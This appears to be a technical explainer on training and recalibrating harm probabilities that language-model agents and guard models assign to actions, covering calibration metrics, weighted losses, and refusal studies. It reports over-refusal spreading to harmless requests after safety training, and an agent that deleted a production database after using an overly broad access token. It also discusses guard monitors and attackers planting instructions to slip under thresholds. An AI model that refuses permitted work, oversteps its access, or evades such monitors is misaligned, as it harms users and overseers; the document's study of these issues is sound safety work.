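# Training and recalibrating the harm probabilities that language-model agents give

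## What a harm score is and how to tell whether it is accurate

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an outside service, and using each result to choose the next step. A harm score is a number from 0 to 1, produced before an action runs, that estimates the probability that the action, or the run it belongs to, will lead to harm. A developer can use these scores to allow routine actions, block dangerous ones and send doubtful ones to a person, provided the scores match how often harm occurs.

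Suppose an agent cleaning up a test database is about to delete a table that looks like a leftover, and the action gets a harm score of 0.02. If such scores are accurate, about 2 in 100 of all the actions that get 0.02 will end in harm. The score may therefore have been right even if this deletion destroys customer records, or far too low even if nothing happens. Because one outcome is such weak evidence, checking a score takes many actions with known results.

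Deletions like this do happen. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging (test) environment when it ran into a credentials problem and used an access token that had broad permissions despite its narrow intended purpose. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a less severe case, in which an agent attempted migrations against a production database.

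The PocketOS call was so destructive because of what its token could access and where the backups were stored, and little of this was visible in the call itself. A harm score is a probability given the information the scorer has, so two scorers can give the same deletion 2% and 40% and both be well calibrated if one of them has looked up where the backups are.

### Where the number comes from

The agent can supply the score itself by writing it as a number, which researchers call a verbalized estimate. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had agents write a confidence between 0 and 1 at every step, with a short explanation of their doubts. These scores measured confidence in succeeding at the task, not the probability of harm.

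A guard model, meaning a separate model that judges whether a request, reply or action is unsafe, can supply the score instead. Guards of this type usually write a verdict word, so researchers get the number from the probability behind the word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the raw output values $z$ (logits) that a guard assigns to its two labels and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

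$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Models in this role already screen tool calls from commercial coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies each action that OpenAI's Codex tries to take outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can act without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks every tool call.

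The remaining option is a small predictor trained on trajectories (records of earlier agent runs) or on features of an agent's plan. *NEXUS* (2026) uses a very simple one, a logistic regression over nine features of a plan, such as its length, its estimated cost and whether it contains steps that delete something or can't be undone. *CORA* (2026), built for agents that operate phone apps, adds a small "risk head" to a vision-language model and trains it on labels of whether each action was harmful. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a table of how likely each kind of state is to follow each other kind, and computes from it how the current run is likely to continue.

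These systems differ in what their probabilities measure. *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps one score for the immediate hazard of an action and another for risk that accumulates over the run. If each of twenty actions carries an independent 1% chance of harm, the run has an 18% chance of harm, so reading a single action's score as the run's score would badly understate the risk.

### Harm score, verdict confidence, success confidence

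Suppose a guard labels the table deletion "safe" and gives that label a probability of 95%. Its verdict confidence, the probability it gives to whichever label it chose, is 95%, and its harm score is 5%. If it had chosen "unsafe" at 95% instead, its verdict confidence would be the same, but its harm score would be 95%. The agent may also give a 98% probability that the deletion will go as planned. This is success confidence, the probability that an answer or task result is correct. It doesn't measure harm, because a deletion can go exactly as planned and still destroy the wrong data.

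A guard's verdict confidence can match its accuracy even when its harm scores are wrong. Suppose a guard labels 100 actions safe and another 100 unsafe, each with 95% confidence. If 10 of the "safe" actions and all 100 of the "unsafe" ones end in harm, the guard is right 190 times out of 200, or 95%, which matches its stated confidence. But the "safe" actions, which a system would let through, have a harm score of 5% and end in harm 10% of the time.

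Even the 5% is only loosely a harm score if the guard learned from annotators' opinions about which texts look dangerous. To check whether it is accurate as a probability of harm, we need outcome labels, which record whether harm followed.

Some scales resemble probabilities but aren't. *ANCHOR* (2026) has a language-model judge rate, from 0 to 100, how much an agent's response would help a user carry out a harmful action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10. When Anthropic studied its auto mode, it graded sessions for severity from 0 to 10, with the deletion of rows from a production database at 7. A 7 on that scale measures how bad the damage is, not how often it occurs, so counting outcomes could not show that the score is miscalibrated.

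### Calibration and discrimination

Harm scores can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the actions scored 10% end in harm. Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

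Dividing every score in a perfectly calibrated set by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every probability ten times too low. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the general proposition that any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC, a measure of ranking, unchanged. The common repairs, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope, are such maps, so they can correct probabilities but cannot make the scores better at separating dangerous deletions from safe ones.

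The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between what the scores claimed and what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar p_k - \bar y_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in group $k$, $n$ is the total number of cases, $\bar p_k$ is the group's average score and $\bar y_k$ is the share of the group that ended in harm. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a paper on extracting facts from police crash reports, defines the measure this way, comparing predicted probability with observed rate. Liu and colleagues instead compare average confidence with average accuracy, which measures verdict confidence. Both measures are called ECE, but one can be zero when the other is not, as with the 200 actions above.

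Guard models have done poorly when calibration is measured by their confidence in their verdicts. Liu and colleagues tested nine open guards on public moderation datasets and found that several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging user prompts and 11.4% for judging model responses. Those were 2024 models reading chat text, so the results are weak evidence of how a current guard would score a database command. But newer guards can still rank harm well while being poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard is among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but has a much higher ECE than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average at 8.75%.

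Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can have a worse problem, which is that their scores leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, while 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. Rescaling can't separate cases that have the same score. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches).

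ECE also depends on how one reduces the confidences an agent states during a run to a single number. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared the agent's last, lowest and average stated confidence with task success. For a standard agent on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, these gave ECEs of 0.306, 0.255 and 0.286 respectively on the same data.

### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures compare each score $p_i$ directly with its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not:

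$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If harm follows with probability $q$ and the score is $p$, the expected penalty is

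$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p = q$. Setting the score above $q$ out of caution, or below it out of optimism, therefore increases the expected loss.

Log loss has its minimum at the same score as the Brier penalty, but it penalizes confident misses much more heavily. If a harmful action was scored 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Log loss is infinite for a harmful action scored exactly zero, so Afrin and Shihab clip all scores at one in a million before computing it. Log loss is therefore more informative about whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, though a few bad misses can dominate the average.

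Proper scores also reflect discrimination, which ECE does not. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent whose actions each had a known probability of failure, meaning that the action was invalid for the task, the rules or the state of the system. Recalibrating the raw failure scores cut the ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. The recalibrated scores were accurate on average but still could not separate most of the actions that would fail from those that would not.

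### Why rare harm is hard to measure

Most agent actions do no damage, but published figures give only a rough idea of how rare damage is. None of the figures here is a base rate, which is the share of all cases in a setting that end in harm. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, and Claude classified 0.8% as apparently irreversible, but many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are harmless. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues show 720 going to review and 7 denied, but a denial is a reviewer's decision and does not show that harm would have followed. Anthropic also reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions, counting only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged.

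The table compares three predictors on 100,000 actions with an illustrative base rate of 0.5%, so 500 of the actions are harmful. The last predictor gives a 40% probability of harm to 1,000 actions, of which 400 end in harm, and about 0.1% to all the others.

| Predictor | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | infinite |
| Always 0.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.031 |
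| 40% on 1,000 actions, 0.1% on the rest | about 0 | 0.90 | 0.0034 | 0.015 |

If 0.5% of actions are harmful, a predictor that always answers 0.5% has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Its ECE is the same as that of a much more useful predictor that finds 80% of the harm in 1% of the actions. Afrin and Shihab rank Brier score and log loss above ECE for this reason. Brier scores also depend on the base rate. A predictor that always answers 0% would score 0.005 here, far lower than the roughly 0.2 that is common on balanced test sets. Brier scores should therefore be compared with that of the constant 0.5% forecast, which the more useful predictor beats by about a third.

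Grouping makes ECE miss even more errors. If the groups are ten equal slices of the range from 0 to 1, nearly every action falls in the slice from 0 to 10%, where errors in the 0.1% scores can cancel errors in the 9% scores. Groups with equal numbers of cases partly avoid this problem.

Sampling error also limits how precisely a score can be checked. If 1,000 actions scored 1% produce 10 harms, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the real risk could be half the score or nearly double it. Halving the width of that interval takes roughly four times as many actions. For actions scored 0.1%, observing no harm in 1,000 of them shows only, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with 40,000 records in the CASEL simulation. Their statistical guarantee carried a margin of about one percentage point, so it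 could not certify an average loss below 1.4%, although the true figure was under 0.5%. They used a conservative bound, and a sharper one would do better, but the rare harmful cases would still have to be found and labeled.

Developers often make up for a shortage of dangerous cases by creating synthetic ones. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer partly on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. This is a reasonable way to measure recall but a poor way to measure calibration, because whoever builds the test set also decides what share of it is harmful.

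Verbalized estimates are also hard to calibrate when harm is rare, because models tend to write round numbers. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* proves that if a model's smallest non-zero answer is $\delta$, and it answers exactly zero in a share $w_0$ of cases, then no assignment of its answers to cases can be calibrated when the base rate is below $\delta(1-w_0)$. For example, a model that writes zero for 40% of actions and at least 1% for the rest has an average score of at least 0.6%, which is too high for a base rate of 0.5% however well it ranks the actions.

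### What a calibrated score permits

Suppose a missed harm costs ten times as much as a needless block. For an action with harm score $p$, letting it run costs $10p$ on average. Blocking it costs $1-p$, since the block is needless only when the action would have been harmless. Blocking is cheaper when $10p > 1-p$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In general the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

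This rule allows the table deletion, which has a score of 2%, but would block it at 12%. If a missed harm is a thousand times worse than a needless block, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, where checking calibration takes the most data.

The rule makes bad decisions when the scores are inaccurate. If actions scored 5% end in harm 15% of the time, for example, it still allows all of them. If mistakes were equally serious for every action, a developer with plenty of labelled outcomes could find the best cut-off by trial, and would need only scores that rank actions well. In practice, some mistakes are much more serious than others. Zhang, Shen and colleagues contrast a read-only search with an irreversible transfer, each with a 20% chance of error, and point out that a gate based on uncertainty alone treats them alike. With a calibrated probability, a developer can take into account how serious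 a mistake would be for each action, without searching for a new cut-off.

The same arithmetic covers a third option, asking a person. If a needless block counts as a loss of 1, a missed harm as 10 and a question as 0.2, and the person always decides correctly, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to run actions scored below 2%, block those above 80%, and ask about the rest. Real reviewers are much less reliable. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and they stopped 13.6% of these commands. At that catch rate, asking never has the lowest expected loss at any score.

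## How training for caution distorts harm scores: derivation and before-and-after comparisons

A developer who thinks a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless block can build that judgement into the threshold, by blocking any action whose probability of harm is above 1/11. The developer can also build it into training, by counting errors on harmful cases ten times as heavily as errors on harmless ones. Such weights are common in machine learning, and the guard model UniGuard is trained with an asymmetric loss. The weights make a model more cautious, but they also change what its score measures.

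### What a weighted loss does to the score

Take an action that leads to harm with probability $p$, and let the scorer report $q$. If errors on harmful cases count $w$ times, the expected log loss is

$$L(q) = -\left[\,w\,p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when $wp/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$. Solving for $q$ gives the best report:

$$q^* = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

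With $w = 1$, this is $p$. With $w = 10$, an action with a true risk of 5% gets a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

The Brier score and every other proper scoring rule lead to the same report. Dividing the weighted loss by $wp + 1 - p$ gives the ordinary expected loss of a forecaster who believes the probability is $q^*$, and such a forecaster does best by reporting $q^*$.

The effect is simplest on the log-odds scale:

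$$\ln\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln w$$

A tenfold weight adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of every action. This shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a developer who checks only the ranking won't notice it. If the developer knows $w$, they can remove the shift by changing the intercept.

Oversampling harmful examples has the same effect as weighting them, because ten copies of an example add as much to the loss as one copy with a weight of ten. Discarding nine in ten harmless examples at random also has this effect on average. Balancing the training set so that half the examples are harmful can imply a very large weight. If 0.5% of real actions are harmful, it multiplies the odds of harm by 199.

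| True probability of harm | Score with a tenfold weight | Score after balanced training (base rate 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 2% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 34% | 91% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.5% |

These figures assume that every harmful case has the same weight. If a developer instead weights cases by severity, with 100 for irreversible damage and 1 for reversible damage, an action with a 1% risk of irreversible damage gets a score of about 50%, while one with a 1% risk of reversible damage gets 1%. The scores no longer rank actions by probability, and no single change to the intercept can correct them. Synthetic dangerous cases can cause the same problem if they cover some tools more heavily than others, because each tool then has its own hidden weight.

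A reward that is linear in the report does more damage. Suppose reinforcement learning pays $q$ when harm follows and $1-q$ when it doesn't. That looks like a reasonable reward for accuracy, but the expected payment is a straight line in $q$:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the best report is 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. If the reward for harmful cases is multiplied by ten, the threshold drops to 1/11. A table deletion with a true risk of 2% then gets a score of 0, and one with a risk of 12% gets a score of 1. All actions on the same side of the threshold get the same score, so no later adjustment can recover their probabilities.

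The derivation applies only to training that scores the probability itself. This includes training guard models to write "safe" or "unsafe", since the usual fine-tuning loss is a log loss on the next word. Safety training for agents often rewards refusing or stopping instead, and never scores any probability that the agent writes down. The derivation gives no basis for predicting whether those written estimates would rise, fall or stay the same.

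### Counting the same caution twice

Suppose one team trains a guard with a tenfold weight on harmful cases, and another team builds the same judgement into the blocking threshold by setting it at 1/11. The system then blocks when

$$q^* > \frac{1}{11} \iff \frac{10\,p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{10} \iff p > \frac{1}{101}$$

so it blocks actions from a true risk of about 1%, not 9%. The two factors of ten have multiplied, and the system behaves as if a missed harm were a hundred times as bad as a needless block.

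Because of this error, the system blocks the table deletion, which has a true risk of 2% but a weighted score of 17%. On the second team's own scale, the expected loss is 0.2 from allowing the deletion and 0.98 from blocking it. The error is worse with balanced training, where a threshold of 1/11 would block any action with a true risk above 0.05%, a tenth of the average risk in the example.

The correct threshold for the tenfold-weighted score is 50%, since $q^*$ equals one half exactly when $p$ is 1/11. A weighted score can therefore support good decisions if whoever sets the threshold knows the weight. They may well not know it when one company supplies the guard and another sets its thresholds.

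Even with the right threshold, the scores are wrong for other uses, such as estimating the combined risk of several actions. If twenty independent actions each have a 1% risk of harm, the true chance that at least one causes harm is 18%, but combining their weighted scores of 9.2% each gives 85%.

### More refusals do not show that scores rose

Most of the evidence on caution concerns refusals, and a rise in refusals can have at least two causes. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal log-odds of harm exceed some cut-off. Training could raise the log-odds by 2.3 for every request, or it could lower the cut-off by 2.3. Both changes produce the same refusals, so we can't tell from refusal rates whether the probabilities changed. To find out, we have to read the scores and compare them with outcomes.

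What refusals can show is whether a model has become better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, or only readier to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two using signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

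$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ (the criterion) means a greater readiness to refuse. Thirteen models received the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The kind of prompt affected the criterion much more than discrimination, with effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The criterion averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.35, which is within the reported range, lowering the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

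Gupta and Tanwisuth changed prompts rather than training. They tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for each of the ten open ones. Their criterion also has the ambiguity described above, because it would fall by the same amount if every internal estimate of harm rose and the cut-off stayed the same.

Examining a model's internal activations can partly resolve this ambiguity. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of three open chat models at the last word of the user's instruction and at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it. At the first point, the activations grouped requests mostly by whether they were harmful, and at the second, by whether the model went on to refuse them. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were mostly grouped with other harmless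 requests at the first point and with other refused requests at the second.

The same researchers pushed the activations in each direction and asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction could change the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at no. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. This before-and-after comparison makes models more permissive rather than more cautious, but it suggests that training can change refusals a great deal with little effect on the model's assessment of harm. However, the models were small and are now old, and closeness to a group of activations isn't a probability that can be checked against outcomes.

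A model's choices can also diverge from its harm ratings. *ManagerBench* (2025) asks models to choose between a harmful option that serves a business goal and a safer one that serves it less well. The models rated the harmfulness of the options much as people did, on a seven-point scale, yet many still chose the harmful option. An agent's behaviour, whether cautious or reckless, is therefore a poor guide to the harm score it would give.

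### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Before-and-after studies of safety fine-tuning do exist for refusals, and they show that refusals increase more for some kinds of prompts than for others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that look toxic, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at one's company, also rose above 20%.

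Lu and colleagues explain the spread by how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any other prompt whose output depends on the weights in a similar way. They measured this similarity and found that it stayed high between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts throughout training. Some of the effect reached ordinary requests. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% early in training. This is the probability that the model generates a refusal, which is different from the probability that the request has a harmful purpose.

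A second experiment is closer to the derivation, because it varies an explicit weight. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned models with a loss that multiplies the harmful examples by $\alpha$ and the benign ones by $1-\alpha$. They then rewrote the harmful training requests to be harmless, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. It refused 71% after training with $\alpha$ at 0.2, and all of them with $\alpha$ at 1, which removes the benign examples from the loss.

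The figure for 0.2 is more interesting than the one for 1 because at that setting each harmful example counts only a quarter as much as a benign one. If that weighting had affected all requests equally, it would have made the model less inclined to refuse. The likely explanation is that the benign examples looked nothing like the rewritten requests. Nearly all the training examples that mentioned filing cabinets and documents were paired with refusals, and the model learned that local pattern. The refusal rate also fell as the researchers moved the wording further from the original, to 45% for the loosest paraphrases.

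When the benign examples came from a general collection of instructions, safety training raised refusals of grade-school mathematics problems from 0% to 96%. Replacing them with 248 harmless examples built from the harmful ones kept refusals to 1%, but protection was slightly weaker. Attacks on one benchmark succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 1.4% when the general collection was used and 86% before any safety training.

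If harm scores behave like refusals, the same thing would happen to a guard trained on destructive database commands and unrelated harmless chat. It would give high scores to nearly every deletion, including the removal of an empty temporary table, while its scores for other actions might hardly change. This distortion would differ from the constant shift in the derivation, and correcting it would require harmless examples that resemble the dangerous ones. Refusals in cybersecurity show a somewhat similar pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a cyber-defence competition and found that legitimate requests were 2.72 times as likely to be refused when they contained terms associated with attacks. Stating that the user had authorization also increased refusals. The study did not compare models before and after safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the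 pattern that training caused.

Refusals may also follow the severity of a harm more closely than its likelihood. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, define the expected harm of a response as

$$\text{Expected harm} = \text{severity} \times \Pr(\text{execution} \mid \text{response})$$

where execution means that the user manages to carry out the harmful act. They didn't observe how often this happens. A language model rated how much money, skill and equipment each act would need, people checked the ratings, and the researchers assumed that costlier acts are less likely. They then compared harmful requests of equal severity. At the middle severity level, an open-weight OpenAI model complied with 34% of the cheapest requests and none of the costliest. The model was thus strictest about the threats that fewest people could carry out, a pattern the researchers call "inverse risk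 calibration".

The name suggests more than the experiment measured. No model stated a probability, so the result concerns which requests a model refuses, not calibration. Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause inside a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, and concluded that its refusal mechanism effectively does not respond to cost. But the internal refusal signal they measured was strongest for the costliest requests, fairly strong for the least costly, and weakest in between. The study included no version of either model from before its safety training, so it leaves open whether that training produced the pattern.

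The finding is a reason to test whether high harm scores go to actions that are likely to cause harm or to actions that sound terrible. It is also a reason not to read refusal rates as risk estimates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) shows why by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. By this measure, models with similar refusal rates across categories have very different exposure from one category to the next.

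### Preference training and overconfidence

The best-known before-and-after result for stated probabilities concerns success confidence. OpenAI reported in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training made its calibration worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the first observed case of a general effect of preference training, which adjusts a model toward the answers that people prefer. The two common methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

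*Restoring Calibration* argues that preference training makes a model strongly favour certain responses, and that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right. To fix this, the paper proposes further fine-tuning on domain knowledge, with a loss that takes calibration into account.

Researchers disagree about how well the repair works. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. The models were chosen because they were badly calibrated, with ECEs from 5.8% for Vicuna-7B to 33.5% for Mistral-7B. Calibration-aware fine-tuning on general instructions lowered Mistral's ECE to 20.4% and Llama's from 17.8% to 17.1%, but raised Vicuna's to 17.5% and OLMo's from 11.2% to 18.1%. The researchers' own method, CALM, spreads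 out the model's probabilities during fine-tuning while holding it to the original task. It lowered ECE on all four models, to between 3.8% and 10.5%, though the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

Jin and colleagues start from models that had already gone through preference training, so their figures show how much calibration improved afterward, but not how much preference training had worsened it. Other work suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration while they trained models on ordinary tasks, including Llama 3 8B on school science questions. Calibration error was lowest early in training and then grew, while accuracy barely improved. A study that found worse harm scores after safety training would therefore need a comparison model that had received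 the same amount of neutral training, because fine-tuning in general could have caused the change.

Overconfidence would also distort a harm score, but by stretching the log-odds away from zero, whereas a caution weight adds a constant to them. If training doubles the log-odds, a true risk of 5% comes out as 0.3%, and a true risk of 80% as 94%. For the low-risk actions that make up most of an agent's work, overconfidence therefore pushes scores down, while caution pushes them up. A model could have both faults. Doubling the log-odds of the 5% action and then applying a tenfold caution weight gives 2.7%, while the reverse order gives 22%. So it would be wrong to assume that a safety-trained agent overstates risk, and the data that could show whether it does are missing.

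Caution training may inflate agents' harm scores. Settling this would take a study that compares one agent's scores before and after safety training and records what happened after each action. A limited search found no such study, so the claim rests on the derivation, which covers only training that grades the stated harm score itself, and on analogy with refusals and answer confidence.

Two related designs come fairly close. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compares forecasts of a model's worst behaviour across several kinds of training, one of which only minimizes risk. It measures how far each forecast is from the highest risk score on new sets of tasks, and it deliberately excludes a rare, dangerous kind of task from the data used to make the forecast. But the forecasts come from a line fitted to a handful of the highest scores, so the design tests how predictable a model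 is after training, not the probabilities the model itself gives.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) trains models to decide whether a read-back, in which someone repeats an instruction to confirm it, contains a dangerous error, and to assign it a risk level. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct risk levels from 24–38% to 91–94%. The training used defined risk levels as labels and did not simply reward caution. That matters because a cautious model can still be inaccurate. Qwen-plus, tested without fine-tuning, rarely rated a case as less risky than its label, but it picked the correct level only 53% of the time.

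### Should a harm score overestimate on purpose?

If caution training inflates harm scores, a developer might welcome this, and there are serious reasons to want scores that are too high.

One argument for inflating scores is that records miss some harms, but that is a reason to correct the records instead. A leaked credential may do damage months later, and a corrupted file may go unnoticed. If logs capture only half of all harms, a score that matches the logs perfectly is half of what it should be. A developer who believes this can double the estimated rate for rare harms and say so, which gives a better estimate of the true rate. An unexplained tenfold weight would make the score five times too high.

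Adversaries are a harder problem because they look for harmful actions that score low. A score of 0.5% may be right for ordinary work but badly wrong once an attacker starts planting instructions in the web pages an agent reads. Past frequencies are then a poor guide to future harm. Raising all the scores together helps little, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. It blocks more harmless actions along with the harmful ones, and the attacker can still search among the actions that remain below the threshold. The scorer needs information about the attack, such as where an instruction came from, or a separate estimate for actions taken under attack.

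Caution about irreversible losses belongs in the threshold for blocking an action, rather than in the harm score. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 2%, since neither is acceptable. If a harm is a thousand times as bad as a needless block, the threshold should be about 0.1%, so calibrated scores are enough to block the action at either risk.

Banks face the same choice when they screen logins. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) keeps the calibrated probability of an impostor separate from the costs of wrongly accepting, wrongly rejecting or challenging a login. If fraud becomes more expensive, the bank can change one cost without changing the probabilities. If the costs were trained into the score, the bank would have to retrain the model, or at least know exactly which weight to remove.

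*NEXUS* applies this separation to agents by first recalibrating its risk score and then choosing thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 on separate validation data. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70 gave an identical F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms, so the test is weak evidence for where to set them. The probabilities also come from a synthetic benchmark of 428 cases and reflect its share of unsafe plans, so applying them to ordinary traffic without adjustment would bring back the oversampling error.

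The argument for the threshold is persuasive when the scores near it are accurate, and with very costly harms this is the hardest thing to establish. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) points out that a low ECE over all cases does not guarantee the right risk among the cases a system lets through. That risk depends on the error below the threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,m(S) - S \mid S < \tau\,\right]$$

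Here $S$ is the score and $m(S)$ is how often actions with that score cause harm. Even when the ECE is only half a percentage point, actions scored 0.1% can cause harm 0.6% of the time. A threshold of 0.1% can't provide the intended protection if the scores around it are wrong by a factor of six.

In this region, a developer does have a reason to act on a number higher than the best estimate. After 1,000 similar actions without harm, the true rate could still be near 0.3%, even if the best estimate is close to zero. A developer who can't tolerate the loss could compare the 0.3% with the threshold. But the developer should store this upper limit next to the estimate, with a label, because only the estimate can be checked against later outcomes and combined with the scores of other actions to give the risk of a whole run.

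## Experiments that adjust scores after training: token probabilities and verbalized estimates

A developer who finds that a guard's scores are too high or too extreme can correct them without retraining the guard. The developer can collect scored actions with known outcomes, fit a curve that converts the old scores into more accurate ones, and apply that curve to every later score. This correction, usually called recalibration, often requires fitting only one or two numbers. But it can't distinguish between actions that received the same original score, so its success depends partly on how the developer obtains those scores.

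### Reading a score from the verdict word

Suppose a guard has to judge the deletion of a database table that looks like a leftover. The developer gives it a prompt containing the safety rules, the agent's recent steps and the proposed command. The prompt ends where the guard would write "safe" or "unsafe". At that point the guard computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. The developer keeps only the logits of the two verdict words and rescales them with the formula given earlier. On the log-odds scale, the harm score is simply the difference between them:

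$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 3.9 lower than the logit for "safe", the score is 2%.

Small choices in this procedure can change the result. Many models have separate tokens for the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which reads confidence from the words "True" and "False", adds up the probabilities of these variants. Rescaling the probabilities of the two verdicts to add up to one can also hide the fact that the model was unlikely to give either verdict. If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 3% and "safe" 2%, and the other 95% goes to words that would begin an explanation, the rescaled score is still 60%. A developer can catch such cases by recording the total probability of the verdict words before rescaling.

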